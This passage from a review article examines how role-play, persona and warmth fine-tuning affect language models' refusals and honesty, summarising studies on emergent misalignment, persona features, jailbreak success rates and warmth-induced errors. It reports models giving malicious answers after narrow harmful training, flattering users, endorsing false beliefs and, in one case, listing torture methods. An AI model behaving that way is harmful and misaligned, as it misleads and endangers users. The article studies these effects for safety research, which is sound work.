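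They flagged an answer as potentially harmful when the second was higher. This flagged 41.27% of Gaston's answers and 40.38% of Krueger's, compared with 27.23% of Queen Catherine's and 19.67% of Hawking's. Gaston's flagged answers were more abrasive and exaggerated than his other answers, while Hawking's were less in character.

The method is somewhat circular. The unsafe instructions included being disrespectful and dishonest as well as ignoring the law, so they would favour rude answers whether or not rudeness weakens refusals. The paper's own training method, SaRFT, provided a better test. It keeps the model close to its original behaviour on the flagged answers. LLaMA refused 87.08% of harmful requests with this constraint, 82.86% when the constraint was applied to the same number of randomly selected answers, and 72.97% with no constraint. The flagged answers mattered more than others,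 but constraining the model on randomly selected answers gave most of the benefit.

*Too Good to be Bad* (2025), a benchmark of villain role-play, gives another reason to expect a conflict. Models known for strong safety training, especially the Claude family, played villains worse than their general chat rankings would predict. They tended to play scheming characters as impulsive and aggressive, perhaps because safety training penalises deceitful language more than open aggression. If a convincing villain has to deceive and safety training discourages deceit, then training a model to play convincing villains works against its safety training.

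Training data can also show characters dealing with hostile users. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes such data from Kuaishou GameMind Lab, which makes role-play models for games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the characters, and a second model played users who were sometimes uncooperative or tried adversarial attacks. If Claude rejected those attacks while staying in character, a model trained on the dialogues could learn to do the same. The characters all came from a single fictional world, so it is unclear how well this would work for a character like Freddy Krueger.

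### Telling the model who it is

The RoleBench experiments changed the model's voice, knowledge and supposed identity together. The "role-play" in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changed much less. It named a job in the instruction, such as a tourist guide in Singapore, and left the training answers unchanged.

GPT-4 wrote those answers about Singaporean culture, and thousands of them contained statements such as "as an AI". Li and colleagues rewrote all the answers in a simpler format, then removed these statements from some versions of the data. They trained three models with LoRA and asked each one 5,000 harmful questions. The table gives the attack success rate.

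| Training data | Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.44% | 16.00% | 4.12% |
| AI statements, no job | 3.06% | 24.00% | 4.34% |
| AI statements, job | 4.50% | 25.98% | 4.28% |
| No AI statements, no job | 39.32% | 37.98% | 5.78% |
| No AI statements, job | 64.22% | 32.80% | 6.36% |

When the answers included AI statements, naming a job made little difference. Without those statements, naming a job raised Llama-3's rate by 25 points but lowered Mistral's by five. Qwen2's rate barely changed on these questions. When Li and colleagues disguised the questions with jailbreaks, naming a job lowered Qwen2's rate from 75.00% to 68.62% with the AI statements and raised it from 83.18% to 89.66% without them. Results were similar for Llama-3 with a medical dataset. Removing the instruction to act as a medical professional lowered its rate from 95.82% to 77.30% on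 disguised questions, but only from 15.34% to 13.92% on plain ones.

The statements about being an AI had a much larger effect than the job, at least in Llama-3. Li and colleagues conclude that these statements bring out the identity the model learned in safety training. This fits the 2023 experiments, in which ten conversations that gave a model a new, obedient identity had the opposite effect. It also matters for role-play products, which usually forbid such statements. The character prompt Zhao and colleagues used instructed the model not to reveal that it was an AI.

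A simpler explanation, though, is that deleting the statements may have removed practice at refusing as well as reminders of the model's identity. GPT-4 often wrote "as an AI" when explaining that it lacked current information, which is close to a polite refusal. Li and colleagues also count ordinary refusals as another way of stating the model's identity. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

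### Emergent misalignment

Models can also take on a bad character from data that never describes one. Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) trained models to write code with security holes, and the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Broad misbehaviour caused by narrow training is called emergent misalignment. Training on harmful medical, financial or sports advice can cause it too.

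Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment with four models and trained a second version of each on secure code. GPT-4o rated the answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers. GPT-4.1 scored 93.3 originally, 41.9 after training on insecure code and 93.6 after training on secure code. The corresponding scores for Qwen3 were 93.1, 61.0 and 82.1. Qwen3 also became much less coherent after training on secure code, so some of that drop in its score may reflect incoherence rather than misalignment.

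Emergent misalignment came from training on harmful data, either code with security flaws or advice that could hurt someone. Warm or witty answers contain neither, so the findings do not show that training on them has the same effect.

The leading explanation does involve character. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found a pattern of activity inside a model that appears when it reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" pattern made misalignment worse, and suppressing it reduced misalignment. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic offer a broader theory, the persona selection model (2026). By predicting text, a model learns to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Further training can then shift the selection, much as evidence shifts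 a belief:

P(character | data) ∝ P(character) × P(data | character)

Suppose the odds favour an honest assistant over a malicious one by 1,000 to 1, and a malicious character is twice as likely as an honest one to write each piece of insecure code in the training data. After ten examples, the odds have shifted by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so the two characters are about equally likely. A kind character is roughly as likely as a cruel one to make a friendly joke, so training on such jokes should hardly change the odds, while training on Gaston's contempt for other people should change them a lot. The persona account therefore predicts roughly what Zhao and colleagues found.

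In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether character matters more than bad content. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance. One version of each model learned from the answers of an "evil" character and another from advice that was merely wrong. The evil versions became far more malicious, while the wrong-advice versions scored near zero for malice. But the score counted only clear intent to harm or control people, or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. The evil answers had demonstrated such intent in training, so the comparison was partly decided in advance. The results for a sycophantic character are more informative about personality, because models trained to flatter users in one of the three fields also flattered them in the others.

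### A darker character or a blurred one

Costa and Vicente think that harmful training also damages the model's ability to tell characters apart and keep each one consistent. They call this persona-model collapse.

Researchers had each model play 100 characters, such as a guide to Himalayan plants, and rate 30 statements about moral values from 0 to 5 ten times as each character. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its ratings before fine-tuning, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after training on secure code. Repeated ratings also became less stable. Across the four models, the measure of stability fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code, so most of the drop also occurred with harmless fine-tuning.

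These results might still come from a model that had simply moved towards a darker character. To test this, Costa and Vicente recorded the activations of Qwen3-235B as it prepared to play each of 1,000 characters, and measured how many directions the differences between characters occupied:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² ÷ Σλᵢ²

Each λ is the variance among the characters along one direction. The participation ratio (PR) is 2 if two directions share the variance equally, and about 1.2 if one of them accounts for 90% of it. Collapse should lower the ratio, but moving every character the same distance in a malicious direction does not change it, because the differences between the characters stay the same.

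In the model's final layer, training on insecure code lowered the ratio by 10.5%, about seven percentage points more than training on secure code did. A uniform shift therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the persona account is still possible, because selecting a darker character need not move every other character by the same amount. The effect was also small in most of the network. Averaged over all 94 layers, insecure code lowered the ratio by only about half a percentage point more than secure code did. Each kind of training was run only once. A questionnaire result supports the same conclusion as the final layer. When the original models played toxic characters, their ratings for care and fairness dropped, but the misaligned models' ratings stayed high. Both processes may well occur together.

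The two accounts imply different risks when retuning a model's personality. If the model selects a character, the risk depends on what kind of person would give the training answers. If characters blur, even benign data may cause some of the damage, as the secure-code results suggest. However, nobody has shown that this milder blurring makes a model answer harmful requests.

### Training for good character

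Several teams have trained models to play benign or actively good characters and tested them before and after the training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a character defined by five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never cheat on a test, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. The last two rules made it easy to check that the training had worked. They trained three versions using invented documents, example answers and then reinforcement learning. The versions differed mainly in the reasons given for the rules.

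Neither the original model nor the trained versions gave harmful answers to plain harmful requests. When requests were rewritten as maths problems, the original gave harmful answers 8% of the time, and character training lowered that rate. But when the models acted as agents in simulated workplaces, two of the three trained versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original. Because avoiding harm was one of the rules, the experiment shows that refusals can survive character training that includes them, but it is weaker evidence about training for style alone.

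Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a better control in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*. They wrote a kind, honest and polite character and had a model answer personality questionnaires as that character. They then added 240 harmful requests, which the character declined in its own voice. The comparison data was the same size and combined ordinary conversations with plain refusals of the same 240 requests. They trained two chat models on each set and measured average attack success rates across five benchmarks.

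| Model | Before | Kind character and refusals | Ordinary data and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 24.08% | 21.94% | 20.59% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.50% | 3.53% | 0.90% |

Both kinds of training made both models safer, and the ordinary data worked better. Pang and colleagues then began each answer with words of agreement, so that the model could not open with a refusal. In this test, the kind character helped Qwen3, whose rate was 1.86%, compared with 6.74% for ordinary data. But it hurt Qwen2.5, raising its rate from 22.50% to 28.58%, while ordinary data lowered it to 17.24%. In models that already refuse, most of the safety gain seems to have come from the explicit refusals, and the kind character brought no consistent benefit.

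Safety training does not always need examples of refusals, however. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes adversarial training on statements from personality questionnaires, with no harmful requests. The only mention of refusal in the training was a sentence in the prompt that allowed the model to decline a question. When the researchers deleted that sentence, the attack success rate on direct harmful requests was still just 4%.

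Training a model to have beneficial traits can also make it harder to corrupt later. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for such traits, then prompted it to play a harmful medical character. Its average alignment score on five health and mental health tests fell from 0.455 to about 0.336, while a baseline model's score fell from 0.395 to 0.144. The two models responded about equally to a prompt for a helpful medical character, so the training had not simply made the model ignore role-play instructions.

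Truthfulness has held up less well than refusals. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a recipe for training small models to take on any of 11 personalities, including humorous, sarcastic, poetic and loving. The developer writes about ten first-person statements describing the character. The model learns to prefer answers that fit these statements over its own earlier answers, then trains on its own reflections about who it is. When a user asks where to buy steroids, the loving, casual and poetic versions of Llama 3.1 8B all steer the user away, each in its own style. This is only one example, and the paper's benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, not refusals.

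One of them, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 54.7% originally, 47.4% with the loving personality and 47.9% with the "flourishing" one, which is meant to tell hard truths. Both drops are more than four times the standard error of the difference. Llama lost three points with the flourishing personality and almost nothing with the loving one, and Gemma 3 4B improved slightly with both. Most of the scores support Maiya and colleagues' conclusion that only their deliberately malicious character noticeably reduced the models' abilities, but Qwen's drop on TruthfulQA, the test closest to honesty, is an exception.

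In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) examined how deeply such training affects a model's internal representations. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 historical characters, such as Darwin, who believed things now known to be false. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to estimate how true the model represented those beliefs to be, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 is typical of true ones. They also had the model assert each belief, then challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

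| Training | Rise on the truth scale | Stood by the false claim when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% |
| Harmful data (emergent misalignment) | 0.28 | 56% |

The misaligned model was tested on different false claims, including denials of historical atrocities, so its figures are only roughly comparable. The probe may also respond to how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model treats it as true. Even so, ordinary role-play training mostly changed what the model said, and the model usually backed down when questioned. After Open Character Training, it defended the character's mistakes about as often as the misaligned model defended its own false claims, although the method does not require harmful data.

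## Training a model to be warm

Unlike villains such as Gaston or Freddy Krueger, a friendly assistant has no cruelty for a model to learn. Warmth fine-tuning is meant to change only how the model phrases its answers, so any harm should come from the friendly manner or from the fine-tuning itself. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute their warm models' factual errors to the friendly manner. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) found that empathetic training can also weaken refusals. But *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) found about as much damage in models trained on similar conversations without the warmth.

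### Rewriting the answers

Ibrahim and colleagues began with about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly. They sorted these by keyword into six types (refusals, factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice and everything else) and sampled equally from each. This gave them 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies, or roughly 270 conversations of each type. They included refusals because leaving them out might have taught the models to stop refusing.

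The study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), lists the keywords that made a reply count as a refusal, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "Unfortunately". The category therefore probably includes some apologies for mistakes and statements that the model lacks an ability, as well as refusals of harmful requests.

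GPT-4o then rewrote every reply to sound like the user's closest and most supportive friend. The researchers instructed it to show empathy, offer reassurance, validate the user's feelings and use an informal "we", while keeping the facts unchanged. They compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals to check that the facts were the same. If the rewriting worked as intended, refusals sounded kinder but were still refusals, so the models were trained on examples of refusing warmly.

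The team trained five models on the result: Llama-3.1 in its 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter sizes, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o. To check that the models had become warmer, they used a score based on an older model, GPT-2. In simplified form, for an answer y, it is:

warmth(y) = log p(y | "My friend said") − log p(y | "The stranger said")

An answer gets a high warmth score if GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability when it is attributed to a friend than to a stranger. The full score also uses other pairs, such as a mentor and an examiner. Human raters agreed that the retrained models sounded warmer. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested each model after two passes.

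### More errors, especially for sad or mistaken users

The researchers tested the models on four sets of questions with known answers. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and Disinfo covers conspiracy theories. MedQA consists of medical exam questions, which they reworded so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative. The models gave open-ended answers, which GPT-4o marked. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the model and the task.

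| Test | Questions | Rise in error rate after warmth fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 500 | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 500 | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | 125 | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | 500 | 4.9 points |

Some of the wrong answers are friendly but fail to correct the user. Most models will say that coughing cannot stop a heart attack, but a warm model told the user it was "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief", according to Ibrahim and colleagues' summary of their study.

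The researchers then added a sentence to each question. It might express an emotion, describe the user's relationship with the model, or say how much depended on the answer. In half the tests, they also added a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London." The table shows the difference in error rates between the warm and original models.

| What the user added | Gap between warm and original models |
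|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 points |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 points |
| A relationship with the model | 6.55 points |
| An emotion | 8.87 points |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 points |
| A false belief | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference, so the emotional effect comes largely from sadness. This is worrying for companionship and counselling products, where many users will be sad.

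Warmth made the models more sycophantic, but that accounts for only about four points of the 11-point gap for false beliefs. The warm models already made about seven points more errors when the user expressed no belief.

The study's abstract gives a different range, an increase of 10 to 30 points, which none of the four task averages reaches. Part of the explanation is that the same effect looks larger on harder questions. The researchers estimated the effect with a logistic regression, which works with odds. Its coefficient for warmth was 0.4266:

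odds of an error (warm) = e^0.4266 × odds of an error (original) ≈ 1.53 × odds of an error (original)

A model that was wrong 4% of the time would be wrong about 6% of the time after warmth fine-tuning, and one that was wrong 35% of the time would be wrong about 45% of the time. These increases of 2 to 10 percentage points are for plain questions, so increases near 30 points must come from particular combinations of model, task and added sentence. For an ordinary question of this kind, the average increase of 7.43 points is a better guide, and it means about one extra wrong answer in every 13 questions.

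### Ruling out other causes

Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks for causes other than warmth.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. GPT-4o judged that the warm and original models refused at similar rates on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests. The drop in accuracy therefore did not come from a general collapse in safety.

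Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers tend to contain more errors. But adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

For the third check, the researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to sound cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the comparisons. Since the conversations were the same, this is good evidence that fine-tuning on them does not have to reduce accuracy.

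The cold models are less useful for measuring the harm from warmth, because cold is a style too. An instruction to be direct may discourage a model from softening a correction, so the gap between warm and cold models may exaggerate that harm. The researchers also trained the cold version of GPT-4o at two-fifths of the warm version's learning rate, because cold training made the model unstable. They made no cold versions of the two smaller models, including Llama-8B, the only model to show general damage.

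The last check replaced training with a system prompt asking for warmth. When the user expressed a false belief, the prompt raised error rates by up to 14 points in Qwen-32B and 12 points in Llama-70B. These increases can't be a side effect of changing the weights.

Making a model less sycophantic can also make it colder. *FIGS* (2026), a study of sycophancy in longer conversations, tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. They were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A system prompt that put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but seven of them failed significantly more often to acknowledge users' feelings properly. About half of the new failures were severe. On a smaller set of conversations, even a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth had this side effect in two of the four models tested.

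Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons for the link. In human conversation, people who want to seem kind often avoid contradicting each other, and a model trained on human text may learn the two together. Human raters who judged the model's earlier answers may also have rewarded warmth over correctness. The study did not test either explanation.

### The same conversations without the warmth

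The four checks lack a same-data control, a model trained on the same conversations with their ordinary replies. Shi and colleagues supplied one. They rebuilt the dataset from the same public source, enlarged it to 15,870 conversations, and again drew a sixth from the refusal category. One version kept ChatGPT's original replies, which they call "no-tone". Another used warm rewrites based on Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version, with the same settings.

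The table shows percentage scores for the original model, the no-tone version and the warm version, in that order. MASK tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise represents as true. The last row shows how often GPT-4o judged answers to risky questions to be safe.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 74, 65, 65 | 82, 73, 76 | 73, 70, 71 |
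| TriviaQA | 66, 64, 60 | 54, 49, 45 | 49, 35, 44 |
| MedQA | 59, 57, 56 | 66, 63, 62 | 68, 58, 59 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 39, 25, 41 | 83, 84, 80 | 82, 55, 59 |
| MASK (honesty) | 50, 34, 42 | 31, 63, 65 | 68, 42, 57 |
| Safe answers | 81, 84, 79 | 93, 87, 89 | 90, 89, 86 |

On the three tests of factual knowledge, no-tone training lowered scores by an average of 7.0, 7.0 and 5.0 points, and warm training lowered them by 5.7, 6.7 and 5.3. Shi and colleagues compared the warm and no-tone versions of three models on ten tests besides the one for empathy. The warm version scored higher in 16 of the 30 comparisons, lower in 11 and the same in three. Someone who tested only the warm models would have blamed warmth for losses that training on ordinary replies also caused.

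Shi and colleagues attribute these losses to distribution shift, meaning that the training conversations differ from the test questions. The training data consists of long, general chats, while most of the tests use short questions with one right answer. Training on long chats may make the model worse at answering such questions, whatever its tone.

Some results don't fit that account. Llama and Qwen3 lost four more points on TriviaQA after warm training than after no-tone training. The share of safe answers was also lower after warm training than after no-tone training, by five points for Llama and three for DeepSeek. Gaps of this size on 500 or 700 questions could easily be due to chance, so they leave open whether warmth is harmful. The MASK results are noisier because that test has only 125 questions. Qwen3's honesty score doubled after either kind of training, which neither distribution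 shift nor warmth would predict.

The control is also flawed, because ChatGPT wrote the no-tone replies while GPT-4o wrote the warm ones. If GPT-4o also improved the replies as it rewrote them, the improvement may have hidden some of the harm from warmth training. It would have been better to have GPT-4o rewrite both sets and change the tone of only one. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold data comes closer to this, since GPT-4o produced both the warm and the cold replies.

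Shi and colleagues also did not repeat the tests on which warmth did the most damage in the earlier study. Their TruthfulQA and MedQA questions were multiple choice, which leaves a model little room to soften an answer or avoid giving one. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also held up well on multiple-choice questions, apart from Llama-8B. The sycophancy test asked for opinions on philosophy, politics and language research, on which the original models already took the user's side in 94% to 96% of cases, so warm training could hardly have made them more agreeable.

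### Where warmth still seems to cost honesty

Some other experiments by Shi and colleagues suggest that warmth itself may lower accuracy. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the warm system prompt from the earlier study. Compared with a prompt that asked for direct and accurate answers, it lowered the model's score from 74.3% to 57.9% on TruthfulQA and from 55.0% to 42.6% on MedQA. Training data cannot explain these drops, because the model was not fine-tuned. But the warm prompt also raised the maths score from 39.0% to 64.6%, so it changed more than the tone. Its detailed instructions may have helped the model organise its reasoning.

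GPT-4o-mini showed a different pattern. Under the warm prompt, its TriviaQA score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%, while its MedQA score fell by only 2.4 points and its maths score fell instead of rising. TriviaQA scoring accepted an answer only if it matched the expected wording after some text clean-up, so a chatty paraphrase of the right answer could have lost marks.

In another experiment, Shi and colleagues built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, to reduce the distribution shift. For one version, GPT-4o answered every question warmly. For a second, it used a tone suited to the subject, such as a firm one for correcting mistakes, which the researchers propose as a remedy. Training on the always-warm version left factual knowledge almost intact, with no model losing more than three points on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA or MedQA, but honesty on MASK fell in all three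 models.

| Model | Original | Always warm | Tone chosen by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

This time, no version was fine-tuned without a particular tone, so the drop from the original could be due to warmth or to fine-tuning itself. The comparison between the two trained versions is more informative because both learned from the same questions. The always-warm version was less honest in every model, by between 7 and 29 points. A firm answer to a mistaken user may also contain a clearer correction, so the two sets of training answers may have differed in content as well as tone. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the paper's title.

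The team also tried reinforcement learning, which is closer to how large developers shape a model's manner. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 emotional messages, and another model scored each response for its understanding of the user, its warmth and whether it met the user's unspoken need. A smaller part of the reward covered clarity, accuracy and other aspects of quality, but the scoring didn't check facts against a reference answer. The model's empathy score on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its score fell from 26% to 20% on MASK and from 35% to 29% on TriviaQA, while its TruthfulQA score and share of safe answers stayed the same. This was one run of one model without a control, and the six-point drop on MASK represents only seven or eight questions.

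Finally, Shi and colleagues put emotional statements before or after the questions, as Ibrahim and colleagues had done. Warm training did not clearly make the models more sensitive to these statements. On TriviaQA, the statements lowered the original Llama's score by four points and its always-warm version's by five. They lowered the original DeepSeek model's score by four points and its warm version's by one. These tests did not combine an emotion with a false belief, the combination for which Ibrahim and colleagues found the widest gap.

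The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold control shows that gentle fine-tuning on a small dataset need not harm accuracy in models of 32 billion parameters or more. Shi and colleagues' no-tone control shows that fine-tuning on ten times as many conversations does harm accuracy in 8-billion-parameter models. Fine-tuning itself therefore probably causes a large part of the damage after warm training in small models, while warmth is the better explanation in the larger ones.

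### Empathetic data and refusals

Both studies kept refusals in their data, and neither found a large loss of safety on harmful requests. Cheung and Yang did find a large loss. In their first experiment, they trained four models on 1,431 examples from each of several collections of empathetic conversation. EmpatheticDialogues contains short chats about emotional situations, ESConv contains emotional support conversations, and the third (Lahnala-style) follows an earlier method for selecting empathetic text. They then measured attack success rates on 300 harmful requests, following Qi and colleagues' 2023 benchmark.

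| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.00% | 59.67% | 36.67% | 94.33% |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 75.00% | 88.33% | 59.00% | 89.67% |
| ESConv | 55.33% | 44.33% | 41.00% | 84.67% |
| Lahnala-style | 78.00% | 83.67% | 79.33% | 88.67% |

The rate rose in eight of the 12 cases. Three of the four exceptions involve Llama, which answered 94.33% of the harmful requests before any training, so its rate had little room to rise. Without Llama, the rate rose in eight of nine cases. The Llama model was probably the base version, since Guo and colleagues measured a rate of 6.20% for the chat version on a similar test.

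These experiments do not isolate the effect of warmth. The datasets consist of conversations in which people comfort each other, with few situations in which an assistant would need to refuse. A model trained on them learns to be kind, but it also learns to write short, conversational replies unlike an assistant's and gets no training in refusing. Cheung and Yang did not train a comparison model on equally chatty but unemotional conversations.

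Their second experiment is closer to the other two studies. They took conversations from the same public ChatGPT source and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies using Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions, producing 3,231 warm examples. They also made a version in which GPT-4o rewrote the users' messages to sound blunt and sceptical but left ChatGPT's replies unchanged.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
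|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.33% | 60.67% | 38.00% | 95.67% |
| Warm replies | 49.00% | 36.00% | 51.67% | 56.33% |
| Original replies, blunt users | 35.67% | 32.33% | 18.00% | 22.33% |

Warm training raised the rate in two models and lowered it in the other two. Qwen's increase is doubtful because its scores before any training varied across the paper's three experiments (40.00%, 40.33% and 51.00%) by more than the nine points that warm training appeared to add. On a second set of harmful prompts, many of them disguised, warm training lowered Qwen's rate from 78.49% to 32.08%. SmolLM3's increase is more convincing because its three untrained scores are within three points of each other and its rate also rose on the second set.

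A third experiment used 1,000 conversations about mental health, again with warm rewrites. Qwen's rate rose from 51.00% to 74.00%, Mistral's barely changed, from 59.33% to 61.00%, and SmolLM3's fell from 39.33% to 25.00%. Warm training therefore made SmolLM3 worse with one dataset and better with another, while Mistral showed the opposite pattern, though only slightly. If warmth itself weakened refusals, the direction of the change should not depend so much on which conversations were used.

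The bottom row of the second table is the paper's best evidence that warm replies do some harm. In all four cases, models trained on ChatGPT's original replies had lower attack success rates than models trained on the warm rewrites, by 34 points for SmolLM3 and Llama. The blunt users may account for part of the difference, as Cheung and Yang think. They propose pairing such users with calm, warm replies to make empathetic training safer. But the scoring method may also account for part of the difference.

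### Warmth and compliance as directions

Cheung and Yang offer an explanation based on the model's activations. They computed directions for warmth and compliance much as Arditi and colleagues had computed one for refusal. For warmth, they compared 100 emotional exchanges with 100 neutral ones. For compliance, they compared 100 harmful requests that Llama answered with 54 that it refused. They took the absolute value of the cosine between the two directions. If the cosine is high and positive, pushing a model towards warmth also pushes it towards compliance. They hypothesize that ordinary warm data links the two directions and that their own data separates them.

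| Average of absolute cosine | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.846 | 0.074 | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| After warm training | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| After Cheung and Yang's method | 0.026 | 0.051 | 0.020 | 0.017 |

The results do not support the idea that a closer link between warmth and compliance caused the damage. A closer link should have raised the cosine in Qwen and SmolLM3, the two models whose attack success rates went up, but warm training lowered it in all four models.

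Apart from the untrained Llama, there was hardly any link to begin with. A cosine of 0.074 corresponds to an angle of about 86 degrees. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average absolute cosine of roughly √(2/(πd)), or about 0.012 for the 4,096 dimensions of a model like Mistral-7B. Mistral's 0.028 is not much higher. The differences between warm training and Cheung and Yang's method are smaller still, and for Qwen the difference is opposite to the expected direction.

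The measurement also has problems. Taking the absolute value hides whether warmth points towards compliance or away from it. The researchers also sorted the harmful requests for every model by how the untrained Llama responded, although Llama refused very little and the other models refused different requests. The one large value, 0.846, comes from the untrained Llama. Cheung and Yang describe the analysis as exploratory, and it doesn't establish whether warmth and compliance share anything inside a model.

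### Why the results on refusals differ

Ibrahim and colleagues found no drop in refusals after warm training, Shi and colleagues found a small drop in safe answers, and Cheung and Yang found large changes in both directions. The three teams used similar warm rewrites, but their studies had little else in common.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Cheung and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
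| Warm training data | 1,617 conversations | 15,870 conversations | 3,231 examples |
| Model size | 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o | 8 billion | 3 to 8 billion |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |
| LoRA rank | 8 (GPT-4o: all weights) | 16 | 32 |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 1 | up to 5 |
| Weight updates (estimated) | 200 | 500 | up to 1,000 |
| Who judged the answers | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Keyword list |
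| Result on harmful requests | Similar refusal rates | Safe answers down 2 to 4 points | Attack success up in two models, down in two |

Cheung and Yang used a learning rate 20 times that of Ibrahim and colleagues and made up to five times as many updates. The experiments on general fine-tuning found that larger updates weaken refusals even when the data is ordinary, so this alone could produce a difference between the studies. It would not explain why Mistral and Llama became safer. Both were weakly trained and had high attack success rates at the start, so training on replies derived from ChatGPT, a more cautious assistant, might have made them more cautious too.

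The content of the data is harder to compare. Cheung and Yang say their source data contains no explicit refusals, but they also say they balanced the conversations by query type, and refusals were one of the types in the procedure they were following. If they included that type, their second experiment had roughly the same safeguard as the other two studies. The collections in their first experiment had no such safeguard and produced the most consistent damage. This agrees with the results of Pang and colleagues, whose models gained most of their safety from explicit refusals, whatever the character.

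The scoring method may affect the measured harm as much as the training does. Cheung and Yang counted an answer as harmful unless it contained one of about 30 phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". A refusal such as "I care about you too much to help with this" contains none of them, so it would be counted as harmful. Their own example of a warm refusal begins "I'm really sorry", which does not match "I'm sorry", though it may match another phrase on the list. The method can also miss a harmful answer, such as one that says "I'm sorry you're going through this" and then gives harmful instructions.

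Warm rewriting removes the stock refusal phrases that the keyword list looks for, and ChatGPT's original replies are full of them. Models trained on those original replies may look safer, relative to the warm models, than they are. Results for the untrained models suggest that the list misses many safe replies. Cheung and Yang measured an attack success rate of 40% for Qwen2.5-7B, while Guo and colleagues measured 7.27% for the same model on the original version of the benchmark. The benchmark covers subjects such as financial advice, where a model can often give a harmless answer without refusing, and a keyword list counts every such answer as a successful attack.

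At least some of the lost refusals are real failures, not scoring errors. When a user asked for step-by-step instructions for torturing someone, one of the warm models named several methods and promised to be there "every step of the way". A human reader would also count that answer as harmful. But without a second judge, nobody can tell how many of the other answers were as clearly harmful.

The evidence suggests that fine-tuning and its data, rather than warmth itself, are the main cause of weakened refusals. Where researchers kept refusals in the training data, made small updates to the model and judged answers by their content, warm models declined harmful requests about as often as before. In Shi and colleagues' tests, a warm system prompt raised the share of safe answers from 77.1% to 84.6% in GPT-4o-mini and from 80.6% to 81.7% in Llama. No study has varied the tone, the size of the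 update and the presence of refusals one at a time, so warmth may still have a small effect on refusals.

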